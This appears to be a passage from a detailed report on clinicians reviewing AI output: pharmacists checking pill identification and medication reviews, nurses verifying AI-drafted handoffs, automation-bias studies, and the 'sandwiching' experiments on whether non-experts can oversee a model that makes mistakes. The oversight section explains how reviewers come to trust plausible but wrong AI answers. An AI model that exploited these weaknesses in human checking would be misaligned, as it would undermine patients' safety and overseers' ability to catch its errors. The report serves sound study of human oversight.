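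The software identifies about 98.5% of pills correctly, but the researchers chose images so that its advice was wrong in 18 of the 100 trials. The table shows how often pharmacists made the correct decision. The figures without AI appear twice because they depend only on whether the bottle was filled correctly.

| AI's advice | Trials per pharmacist | No AI | AI without uncertainty | AI with uncertainty |
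|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a correct drug (right advice) | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Reject a wrong drug (right advice) | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Reject a correct drug (wrong advice) | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Accept a wrong drug (wrong advice) | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

AI advice did the clearest harm when it told pharmacists to reject a correct drug. They then rejected the drug 18.8% of the time without the uncertainty display and 13.8% with it, compared with 5.4% when they worked alone. Across all trials, however, pharmacists were more accurate with AI (94.2% without the display and 93.1% with it) than alone (91.3%).

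The experiment provides very little evidence about the most dangerous situation, in which the AI approves a wrong drug. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, for a total of 30 decisions in each group. The pharmacists with the uncertainty display got 25 right and those without it got 23. Lester and colleagues conclude that the display protected against bad advice, but a difference of two decisions is too small to support this. There are also too few decisions to establish whether the AI's approval made pharmacists less accurate than they were without the AI.

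Harder images may explain some of the harm from false alarms. The researchers used images that the software had actually misidentified, which may also be difficult for people, and the trials without AI used different images. The pharmacists also learned after every trial whether their decision had been right, according to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), which describes the same experiment. Hospital pharmacists seldom find out so quickly and would probably take longer to notice that an AI was unreliable.

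### Showing the AI's uncertainty

The uncertainty display in the pill experiment was a chart of 50 predictions by the software. A tall green peak meant that the predictions agreed, indicating high confidence, while a flat spread of colors indicated low confidence. Pharmacists who saw the chart caught more wrong drugs when the AI advised rejection, but they also rejected more correct drugs that the AI had approved. This tradeoff may be worthwhile in a pharmacy, because rejecting a correct drug usually just leads to a second check, whereas accepting a wrong one can harm a patient.

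Lester and colleagues suggest that the chart may have made pharmacists more cautious. But caution can't fully explain the results, since pharmacists with the chart were less likely than those without it to reject a correct drug when the AI wrongly told them to. Perhaps the chart also helped them recognize some of the advice they should doubt. Kim and colleagues found that pharmacists with the chart trusted the AI more by the end, but also lost more trust when it approved a wrong drug.

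The same research group drew a different conclusion from pharmacists' eye movements, favoring a simpler display. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (2025), pharmacists with the chart typically looked at the photograph of the filled bottle for 0.92 seconds, compared with 0.80 seconds for those without it. The researchers took this as a sign of extra mental effort, but the extra looking may be useful if it is how pharmacists notice that the pills are wrong.

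Pharmacists with the chart looked longer at the photograph but made their decisions faster overall. They were also about seven years younger on average than those without it, so the chart may not be the reason they were faster. The speed and eye-movement results don't settle whether a hospital should show uncertainty, and a chart of image predictions may work quite differently from a language model's statement that it is "fairly sure" about a dose.

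Citations meant to help a reviewer can also make wrong advice more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered questions with and without a language model. When the physicians were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it had no supporting citation and 77% if it had one. But when they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a citation and only 35% with one. Pharmacists should therefore open a reference given for a dose before treating it as evidence.

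### Noticing a problem but misjudging it

An AI system can correctly flag a problem and still mislead the pharmacist about what the problem is. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) ran gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on the coded records of 277 patients in England. They chose patients with a range of risks, and a clinician with expertise in medicines judged the results.

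The clinician decided that 206 patients had a problem that required action, and the AI had flagged all of them. But it had correctly identified all the problems for only 121 of the 206 (58.7%). It also flagged 12 of the 71 patients who had no such problem. When the researchers also counted the proposed remedy, the AI's output was entirely right for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%).

The perfect detection rate is probably an overestimate, because the clinician saw the AI's output while reviewing each patient and may have overlooked the same problems. The researchers ran the AI ten times per patient and calculated from the variation in its answers that it should have agreed with a fixed set of judgments about 87.8% of the time at most, yet it agreed with the clinician 95.7% of the time.

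The AI's mistakes were rarely about pharmacology. Of 178 failures, 25 were factual and 153 came from misjudging the patient's situation or how care works in practice. The AI flagged one patient's two strengths of ramipril as a duplicate, although the prescriber had combined 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets to make a dose of 3.75 mg. The researchers had told the model in its instructions that such combinations are common. The AI also recommended restarting all the heart medicines that a frail 80-year-old woman with heart failure had stopped taking nine months earlier. The clinician considered this inappropriate at her stage of life.

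Most of the failures would have caused no harm (48.3%) or mild harm (43.5%) if someone had followed the advice without checking it. The model also had no access to written notes, which might have explained why a drug was stopped. But the mistake about the 80-year-old's medicines is serious for discharge summaries, because a drug may be missing from the list on purpose. A pharmacist can investigate the AI's flag without accepting its explanation or remedy.

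### Drugs missing from the AI's own list

An AI has to read lists of medicines completely before it can compare them. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, Pator (2026) asked five open models to list the current medicines of 200 simulated patients, using records in four formats. In 15 of the 20 model-format combinations, the models were more likely to leave out a current drug than to add one that didn't belong. The other five were ties, four of them from a model that gave no usable answers.

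Small models had the most trouble with long lists. Mistral-7B found 96% of the current drugs for patients who took one, but only 24% for patients who took eleven. Mistral-7B's combined score for completeness and accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.91 when the record was written in plain sentences with current medicines first. Llama 3.3, a model about ten times larger, remained nearly perfect for patients with up to 16 drugs when the record was in the format that worked best for it.

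All five models are old, and a current leading model would probably make few mistakes on this task. The finding still matters for hospitals that run small models on their own servers to protect patient data, as the Shanghai hospital did. Pator tested no models between 8 and 70 billion parameters (a measure of model size), so Qwen3-14B could perform like either the smaller or the larger models. A hospital should test such a model on its longest medication lists.

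The task was also easier than real reconciliation because every entry in the simulated records was marked as current or not, whereas a hospital's records may conflict on whether the patient still takes a drug. However, the scoring made the models look worse than they were, because it counted a drug as missing if the model wrote its name slightly differently.

### When to show the advice and what to flag

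Pharmacists should usually reconcile the medicines before they see the AI's flags, just as they should before opening its draft. None of the three accuracy experiments tested this order, and evidence from other fields is mixed. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which physicians diagnosed more accurately when they saw advice after giving their own first answer. In another, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice first, because those who saw it afterwards rarely changed their minds.

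Late advice can also annoy people. In Kim and colleagues' own experiment with 50 pharmacists, trust in the AI fell by about 18 points out of 100 when it challenged a correct decision they had already made, and by about 16 when the wrong advice was visible from the start. The researchers didn't report accuracy, but they suggest that the AI should interrupt only when it is confident. A hospital could also ask pharmacists to record a reason for dismissing each flag about a high-risk drug, so that they don't just keep their first answer.

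Reconciling first takes time, so the hospital would lose some of the savings seen in Shanghai. It seems reasonable to show the flags at once for routine questions that can be answered from the package insert, such as whether a tablet's dose is within the labelled range. Someone should still check a sample of the unflagged prescriptions, as Liu and colleagues recommend.

The most useful flags probably concern drugs that appear on one list but not another, because the pharmacist may not think to look for them. A flag should give the conflicting entries without recommending what to do. "Ramipril stopped on day 3, no reason found, absent from discharge list" is safer than "Restart ramipril". The software should not put a green tick beside unflagged drugs, since a tick might discourage the pharmacist from checking them.

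Flags also have to be rare enough for pharmacists to take them seriously. Liu and colleagues calculate that about 80% of their AI's flags were right when 29% of prescriptions were inappropriate, but only about 35% would be right if 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate. The pill experiment suggests that false alarms can cause wrong decisions as well as waste time. A hospital where errors are uncommon should limit flags to the most serious problems or require stronger evidence for each one.

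Pharmacists should make some decisions, such as the right dose for a particular patient, before they see any recommendation. The right dose depends on kidney function, test results and local guidelines. The AI can collect the heart failure patient's creatinine and potassium results, but the pharmacist should decide whether furosemide 40 mg suits her before reading the model's recommendation. The evidence for this rule is weak, because AI advice was associated with worse detection of dosing errors in Singapore and better detection in Shanghai. A hospital could relax the rule if its own tests show that a newer model improves dosing decisions.

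Pharmacists should also judge for themselves whether someone stopped a drug deliberately, whether the treatment still fits the patient's goals and how to make a change safely. The NHS model correctly identified amitriptyline as a problem for a 76-year-old woman but recommended that she stop it at once, when she needed to reduce the dose gradually. A pharmacist who checked only whether the problem was real would have approved an unsafe plan.

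## Checking handoff content with nurses

Nurses are the obvious people to check a handoff because much of it concerns what they have seen at the bedside. Pharmacists, by contrast, can check most medicines without meeting the patient. Studies, mostly of physicians, suggest that well-organized handoffs reduce harm. There is much less evidence on how well nurses catch errors in an AI draft.

### What the outgoing nurse knows at first hand

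A nursing handoff has to cover why the patient is in hospital, their history and present condition, recent changes in treatment, and what the next nurse must do. Many hospitals organize this under the headings situation, background, assessment and recommendation (SBAR). The nursing textbook chapter *5.3 Safety Strategies* adds the findings of a head-to-toe examination and details of equipment such as IV lines, catheters and drainage tubes. A bedside guide from Vanderbilt University's medical center (VUMC, 2021) has nurses inspect the IV sites, tubing and wounds during the handoff, get two signatures for drips, and ask whether the patient and family have anything to add.

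The outgoing nurse has seen much of what the handoff covers in person, while a model has only the record. The record often contains what someone ordered or planned, which may differ from what happened.

| Item | What the nurse has seen | How a draft could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lines and drains | Which ones are in place and working | Lists a catheter that came out at noon |
| Mobility | How far the patient walks and with how much help | Repeats an assessment from two days ago |
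| Food and fluids | What she ate and drank | Gives the diet the doctor ordered |
| Skin and wounds | How the skin looks today | Copies an old measurement |
| Behavior | Whether she is more confused or frightened than before | Repeats "alert and oriented" from admission |
| Tasks still due | What the nurse had no time to do | Treats an ordered task as done |

Nurses' memories can also be wrong. A nurse at the end of a 12-hour shift may confuse two patients' drains or forget when a patient last had pain relief. Nurses therefore need to check the draft against the record as well as their memory.

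### The I-PASS format

I-PASS is a handoff format whose letters stand for its five parts. Researchers first tested it with resident physicians, who are still in training, and later adapted it for nurses. The examples show what a nurse might tell the night nurse about the heart failure patient on the evening of day 3.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | Stable now, but could get worse overnight |
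| Patient summary | Heart failure with a new kidney injury; potassium 5.9 today, spironolactone stopped |
| Action list | Repeat the potassium test at 10 p.m.; weigh her at 6 a.m. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If potassium reaches 6.0 or her heartbeat becomes irregular, call the doctor at once |
| Synthesis by receiver | The night nurse restates the plan and asks questions |

The restatement at the end of the handoff is itself a check. If the night nurse mistakenly says "potassium at six and weight at ten", the outgoing nurse can correct it on the spot. Restating a plan can also reveal gaps, because the person who has to carry it out may ask who will draw the blood or which doctor to call. But it can't show that the plan was right, because the night nurse may accurately repeat a false line that the outgoing nurse read out from an AI draft.

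*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) describes the main trial, in which nine hospitals taught I-PASS to residents on children's wards. The researchers compared 10,740 admissions from before and after the training. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries from medical care fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Unpreventable injuries stayed about the same (3.0 and 2.8), which makes it more likely that better handoffs caused the improvement. Spoken handoffs took 2.4 minutes per patient before the training and 2.5 afterwards.

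The trial had no separate control group, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The residents also received workshops, feedback from senior doctors and reminders, so the results don't show how much the receiver's restatement contributed. Errors involving medicines hardly changed, going from 12.0 to 11.1 per 100 admissions, so a better handoff is no substitute for the pharmacist's check.

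In a later program, injuries related to handoffs fell by 42%, according to Landrigan (2024) in *AHRQ Grant Final Progress Report*. The improvement was similar across types of clinician and settings. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) also reviewed the research on handoffs within a single hospital unit, and its *Making Healthcare Safer IV* (2023) concludes with moderate certainty that I-PASS improves patients' outcomes. Almost all of the studies in the review were of physicians handing over to physicians, mostly in teaching hospitals.

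Research on SBAR involves nurses more, but it is weaker. AHRQ describes an earlier review of 11 studies, all of which included nurses. Five found significantly better patient safety, and about a third found no benefit. Some studies also used SBAR outside handoffs, such as when telephoning a doctor about a patient in danger.

*Effects of the I-PASS Nursing Handoff Bundle on communication quality and workflow* covers nurses on a pediatric intensive care unit in 2011 and 2012. According to *Study* in Becker's Hospital Review, spoken handoffs were better after the training at covering the severity of illness, the patient summary and the to-do list, and at giving the receiving nurse a chance to ask questions. These improvements in communication don't show whether patients came to less harm.

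### Errors in AI-written emergency handoffs

None of those studies involved AI drafts. In *Generative AI Summaries to Facilitate ED Handoff*, Genes, Simon and colleagues had GPT-4 write I-PASS handoffs for 50 patients moving from a New York emergency department to inpatient teams between February and April 2024. The emergency clinicians rated the drafts during their shifts, giving a median of 4 out of 5 for quality and usefulness. They raised safety concerns about three of the 50 drafts (6%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

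The clinicians' comments are more informative than the scores. Six noted missing medicines, laboratory results or other essential details. Eight disagreed with how the model described the patient's stability, vital signs or tests and examinations. Stability matters especially because illness severity comes first in I-PASS and influences how soon the next team sees the patient. A model may call a patient stable because her latest blood pressure is normal, when the nurse knows the patient needed two bags of fluid to raise it to that level.

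The raters were the clinicians sending the patients, so they were well placed to notice a wrong description. Genes and colleagues did not ask the inpatient teams, who might have wanted different information. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one would probably leave out less and describe patients better, although no model can include a change that nobody has written down.

### Checking a draft before handing over

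No published trial appears to have tested a complete procedure for nurses checking AI-written handoffs. The errors above and the I-PASS research suggest the following steps for the outgoing nurse.

1. Compare the draft with the patient. Look at the lines, drains, skin and oxygen supply, and consider whether the draft describes her behavior and walking as they are today.
2. Compare the draft with the flowsheet, the part of the record where nurses enter timed observations such as blood pressure, urine output and fluid intake.
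3. Look for stale information. For anything that can change during a shift, find the latest entry and check that the draft agrees with it.
4. Confirm the pending tasks. For each one, check that it is still due, who will do it and whom to tell about the result.
5. Correct the draft and add what is missing. Refer a doubt about a medicine to the pharmacist and a doubt about the diagnosis to the physician.
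6. Hand over aloud, at the bedside if possible, and have the incoming nurse restate the plan.

Suppose the heart failure patient's draft has the line "urinary catheter in place, draining well", but the nurse removed the catheter at noon. The nurse would find the error on looking at the patient. The nurse would then have to delete the line and add a task missing from the draft, because someone has to make sure that the patient can pass urine without the catheter. Comparing the draft with this morning's notes would have revealed neither the error nor the omission.

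The nurse has to correct the written handoff before the spoken one. If the nurse only mentions the removed catheter aloud, the night nurse will know it is out, but the written handoff will still be wrong. A model may then use that handoff as a source for the discharge summary.

Like the pharmacist, the nurse should make a list before opening the draft. It can be very short, for example "catheter out at noon, hasn't passed urine, daughter worried about going home".

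### Drafts in use in Taipei

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest deployments, at three hospitals of Taipei Medical University. From October 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted the nursing handoff for most inpatients. Software retrieved the data for one section at a time and gave it to the model with instructions to use nothing else. A nurse then had to review and correct the draft and press a button to confirm it.

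In the month before the change, nurses took an average of 3.45 to 4.32 minutes per patient, depending on the hospital and shift. Over the next three months, they averaged 1.17 to 2.54 minutes. After adjusting for hospital and shift, the researchers estimated that nurses saved 63 seconds per patient, and that the three hospitals together saved 474 to 981 hours a month. The monthly estimate is probably too low because they multiplied the time saved by the number of patients, although there were about five times as many handoff documents.

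Nurses edited between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month, so they were not just confirming everything. But Chen and colleagues did not classify the edits or record the reasons for them, so an edit may have corrected a dangerous mistake or only changed the wording. Nobody counted the errors that nurses missed, and a draft may have gone unedited because it was accurate or because the nurse did not read it closely.

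The reported reviewing times don't help either. In every hospital, shift and month, nurses' reviewing time is about 6.7 times the model's drafting time. Separate measurements would not give such a constant ratio, so the researchers probably estimated how the total divided between the two.

During development, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. The team told it not to introduce new values and required nurses to review every draft, but considered the remaining risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and had the software display the measurements directly. This is better than relying on nurses to notice a false temperature, and it leaves them more time for the parts of the draft that software can't simply copy.

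The system also gives the model only recent data, such as laboratory results from the past 48 hours and scan reports from the past 24. These limits help keep old information out of the handoff, but they can also cause omissions. By day 6, the heart failure patient's potassium of 5.9 from day 3 would no longer appear, although it explains why she is off spironolactone. If there are no recent scans, the model writes "No radiology reports available", which a nurse new to the patient could take to mean that no scans have been done. A nurse checking the draft should know the time limit for each section.

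The model also writes recommendations for nursing care, such as what to monitor and which problems to deal with first. Nurses previously entered these themselves in a blank field. A recommendation has no single source in the record, so nurses can't confirm it the way they would a catheter or a weight, and have to judge whether it is good advice.

### The HCA pilot and what its ratings measure

HCA Healthcare built a similar tool called Nurse Handoff with Google and piloted it in five hospitals. Google's *Can AI save nurses millions of hours of paperwork?* explains that nurses see the patient's record on one side of a mobile screen and the AI text, with citations, on the other. They can add their own notes throughout the shift, while events are fresh. Before the pilot, a group of nurses reviewed the model's output three or four times and marked what was unnecessary, repetitive, inaccurate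 or missing.

*How HCA and Google built a nurse-approved AI tool*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that nurses at one hospital rated the tool 86% accurate and 90% helpful. Google, which has a commercial interest in the tool, uses "factual" instead of "accurate". Neither account explains whether 86% is the share of statements that were right, the share of handoffs without an error, or an average of nurses' opinions.

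Even a clearly defined rating would not show what share of errors nurses catch. Nurses can only mark down the errors they notice, so careless reviewers would rate the tool higher than careful ones. Suppose that nurses rate 100 drafts and find mistakes in 14. The rating is 86% whether those were the only drafts with mistakes or 40 drafts had mistakes and the nurses missed 26 of them.

Time saved has the same weakness, because a nurse who confirms every draft without reading it saves the most time. The saving in Taipei is valuable if the drafts are good and nurses still check them, but the hospital can't tell either from the logs. To measure how often nurses catch errors, a hospital has to know which drafts contain errors before the nurses see them.

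### Nurses and physicians given wrong advice

Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) made that kind of measurement with nurses in a different task. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, 223 physicians and nurses looked at photographs of wounds and judged whether moisture had softened the surrounding skin (maceration). They did this first alone and then with advice from an image-recognition system, making 1,338 decisions with the advice.

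Kücking, Hübner and colleagues' *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (2024), which appears to be an earlier analysis of the same experiment, gives more detail. Each participant judged six photographs alone and six with AI advice. The advice was wrong for half of the photographs, and the researchers had not told participants it could be wrong. Experts at two university hospitals had already decided the right answers.

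The 2026 analysis gives the effect of each factor as an odds ratio. The odds of a correct decision are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

| Factor | Odds ratio for a correct decision |
|---|---|
| Correct AI advice, compared with wrong advice | 10.0 |
| High accuracy before seeing any advice | 2.44 |
| Longer work experience | 1.89 |
| Female participant | 1.55 |
| Relevant formal qualification | 1.40 |

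For example, if a group judged 60% of wounds correctly when the advice was wrong, an odds ratio of 10 means it would judge about 94% correctly when the advice was right. Longer experience would raise the same 60% to about 74%, so it helped far less than correct advice did. Overall, the researchers found no clear benefit from introducing the AI, which is unsurprising because half of its advice was wrong. A useful product would be right much more often, although nurses might then be less prepared for its mistakes.

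The earlier analysis measured how often people agreed with wrong advice, counting "not sure" as half an agreement. The rate was 29% for people with certified training in wound care and 46% for those without it. It was 39% for nurses and 38% for physicians, but after Kücking and colleagues adjusted for training, skill and other factors, the physicians' rate was about 9 percentage points lower than the nurses'. The 2026 analysis measured the accuracy of all decisions made with AI and found no significant difference between the professions.

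Skill at the particular task therefore seems to protect people from the AI's errors more reliably than their profession does. This fits the finding that trained pharmacy technicians took medication histories as well as pharmacists. The people with the least skill at the task stand to gain the most from the AI, but they were also the most likely to follow it when it was wrong.

Experience may give even less protection once people trust a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

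A nurse checking a handoff has more to go on than these participants, who had only an image. The nurse can touch the skin around the wound, remember how it looked yesterday and ask the patient whether it hurts. People probably defer less to a draft that contradicts what they have just seen, but neither experiment tested this. The results apply more directly to content that the nurse has to judge, such as the care recommendations in Taipei. A cautious hospital could have nurses write their own recommendations before comparing them with the model's.

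The experiments don't show how accurate a drafting tool has to be. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, estimates by simulation that AI advice must be right at least 89% of the time to keep errors below 10% when new nurses make complex decisions. But the simulation's data on how people rely on AI came from members of the public predicting the results of speed dates, and the main version of the model assumes that nurses are always right when they ignore the AI. Tajima presents the 89% figure as an illustration, so HCA's tool, at 86%, shouldn't be judged against it.

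### What a nurse can't confirm

The outgoing nurse should check the draft before leaving, because the incoming nurse has not yet seen the patient and can compare the draft only with the record, which may contain the same mistake. A bedside handoff helps because the nurses can look at the drains and wounds together. AHRQ's *Strategy 3* recommends including the patient and family, who may notice that something is wrong or missing. Even then, the incoming nurse cannot see how the patient has changed, for example that a confused patient was much clearer that morning.

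The outgoing nurse may also know about only one shift. This matters little for a handoff note but a lot for a discharge summary, which describes the whole stay. The nurse on duty on the last day can confirm how the heart failure patient walks now but may not have seen her on day 3, and the nurse who taught her daughter to weigh her may be off duty. In that case, the nurse on duty could ask the daughter to demonstrate, which would also show whether she remembers how.

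A consultant's reasoning isn't visible at the bedside. A nurse may know that a cardiologist came on day 4 and that the furosemide dose changed afterwards, but not why the cardiologist chose that dose or what would justify another change. In Taipei, the model summarizes consultants' findings and recommendations, and the nurse confirms them together with the rest of the handoff. A nurse could notice that "severe" had become "moderate" by comparing the summary with the consultant's note, but deciding whether the summary has dropped an important condition or misstated the argument takes knowledge of the specialty. The software should therefore let the nurse confirm the bedside content separately, so that the final signer doesn't assume the nurse has also checked the cardiologist's reasoning.

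## Checking specialist content without specialist knowledge

Ward clerks, pharmacy technicians, nurses and sometimes even the final signer can find it hard to check a cardiologist's reasoning or an oncologist's treatment plan. AI can explain unfamiliar terms, find the evidence and give its own verdict. Sandwiching experiments test whether such help lets people judge what they could not judge alone. The first experiment had more encouraging results than most later ones.

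### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues used two tasks. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of practice exam questions that often require specialized knowledge. In the other, they answered a question about a story of about 5,000 words in five minutes, which was not long enough to read it all. Four people per task answered 100 questions alone and another 100 while chatting with an Anthropic model that often made mistakes.

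| Correct answers | Exam questions | Questions about a story |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Individuals using the model scored about ten points above the model's best result on both tasks, but they fell about 15 points short of the experts on the exam questions and 17 on the stories. The expert figures are only rough targets, because the exam figure is an estimate of what a committee of experts might score and the story figure comes from people who had no time limit.

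The experiment was small, and the researchers left out the best of the five people hired for each of the two tasks. Those two people had scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model, so they were hardly non-experts. Leaving them out also made it harder to notice cases where the model's help was useless. As in the pill experiment, participants saw the right answer after every question, which showed them which ways of questioning the model worked.

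The model also made people more confident, and sometimes overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When their combined vote had 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat a less expert reviewer's certainty as proof that a specialist claim is correct.

On exam questions, people asked the model for definitions and single facts before asking about the whole problem, and some asked it separately whether each answer was true or false. With the stories, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked for the quotation in the text. The second method is much closer to checking a summary against a record.

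### Answering what they knew and copying the rest

A person can beat both their own score and the model's by answering the questions they know and copying the model's answers to the rest, without judging anything the model wrote. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, obtained the transcripts of the conversations, looked at how people had reached their answers, and suggest that this strategy explains some of the improvement on the exam questions.

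*Confirmation Bias*, the shorter conference version by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), reports that people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. They did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model. If cross-examining the model had been the main source of the improvement, longer conversations should have led to better answers. But people may have talked longer about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't prove that cross-examination was useless.

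By a rough calculation, people could have reached their score simply by copying the model when they didn't know the answer. People who score 57% alone on four-choice questions might know 43% of the answers and guess the other 57%, getting a quarter of those right, which adds about 14 points. If they had copied the model on the questions they guessed, and it was right on 57.2% of them, they would have scored about 76%, close to the actual 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because the model was probably less accurate on the questions people found hard, and people can't always tell which answers they know.

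This strategy becomes less useful as models improve. If a model is right 90% of the time, people who know 43% of the answers would add about four points to its score, assuming its mistakes are unrelated to what they know. If the model correctly answers every question they can answer, they would add nothing. A ward clerk who checked oncology claims this way would contribute very little.

The story questions are different because nobody could know the answers in advance. For these questions, Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy. The improvement probably came from using the model to find evidence, which is encouraging for reviewers who have the record in front of them.

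### Growing confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and few participants could do much better than guess.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, first alone and then after chatting with GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answers were right on three of each person's four. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but copying the model's direct answers would have scored 75%.

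Some people caught the model's mistakes. Each person had one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 people got it right. In 20 of these cases, the model gave the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, people found contradictions in what it wrote or pieced together the right answer from its replies. That is real oversight, but it depends on the model being inconsistent. A better model that is wrong about something will probably be wrong every time, so reviewers won't have contradictions to find.

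The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave their own estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research.

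The freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 75%. Experts thought only about 40% of the AI's suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, which may be why the list didn't help. Doing research made both groups more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened among the participants who were paid $15 for each correct answer.

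Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. For example, if an answer about surgery contains five true statements and a false conclusion, someone who looks up the statements and finds them correct may trust the conclusion more, even though they haven't checked it.

Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held the best participants back, and the ten were not assigned at random. But the narrow range among the 106 is what we would expect if most of them followed the AI.

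### Skin diagnosis by the public and by physicians

The evidence closest to clinical work comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026). In the study, 623 members of the public judged whether moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence level. Some also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered most, similar photographs, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images.

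People were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% with AI. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

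The written explanation helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. It still had the best overall result, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a weaker AI, written explanations would do more harm than good if the AI was right less than about 61% of the time. People couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones, and they followed correct predictions even when dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor. Explanations of wrong predictions described real but ambiguous features, such as a slightly uneven border, as signs of cancer, and seldom included invented features.

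The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of various skin conditions. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports the lead author's interpretation that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas other people use the explanation to form an opinion.

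This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the two groups had different tasks. Wrong AI advice can lower accuracy much more among people who are right 70% of the time than among physicians who are right 11.5% of the time. The AI was also right about roughly 80% of the images. Many physicians included its correct diagnosis among their three, but they often didn't put it first. So their resistance to errors may partly reflect general caution about AI rather than an ability to recognize when it was wrong.

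A comparison with 320 medical students is more informative, since they did the same task as the physicians. Xu, Hu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they gave correct answers only when the AI was right, and this was more common among the students. The measure is imperfect, because someone who knows little about skin will often misjudge cases that are hard for the AI, with or without its influence, and would then count as deferential. But the finding agrees with the wound experiment, in which people with certified wound-care training followed wrong advice less often. Together, these studies suggest that knowing the subject gives some protection against wrong advice, and a reviewer of unfamiliar specialist claims doesn't have that protection.

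AI can also mislead specialists. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians who worked in dermatology answered questions in their own field. The AI led them to correct 110 wrong answers but also to abandon 23 right ones.

### The AI-only baseline

Comparing people who have AI with people who don't can make AI help look better than it is. Suppose a reviewer who is right about 60% of specialist claims works with an AI that is right about 90%. The reviewer follows the AI on 80% of the claims, whether or not it is right, and judges the other 20% alone. The team's accuracy is then:

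0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84

With the AI's help, the reviewer's accuracy rises from 60% to 84%, but the AI alone would have been right 90% of the time. In 100 claims, the reviewer and AI together make 16 errors, six more than the AI would make alone. A trial could still report the reviewer's improvement as a great success.

Tajima gives the general formula for the error rate of a reviewer and an AI working as a team as R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − p), where R is how often the reviewer follows the AI, A is the AI's accuracy and p is the reviewer's own accuracy. If the reviewer is equally likely to follow the AI whether it is right or wrong, the team's accuracy falls between the reviewer's and the AI's. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI then makes the team less accurate than the AI alone, and the gap grows as the reviewer follows the AI less often.

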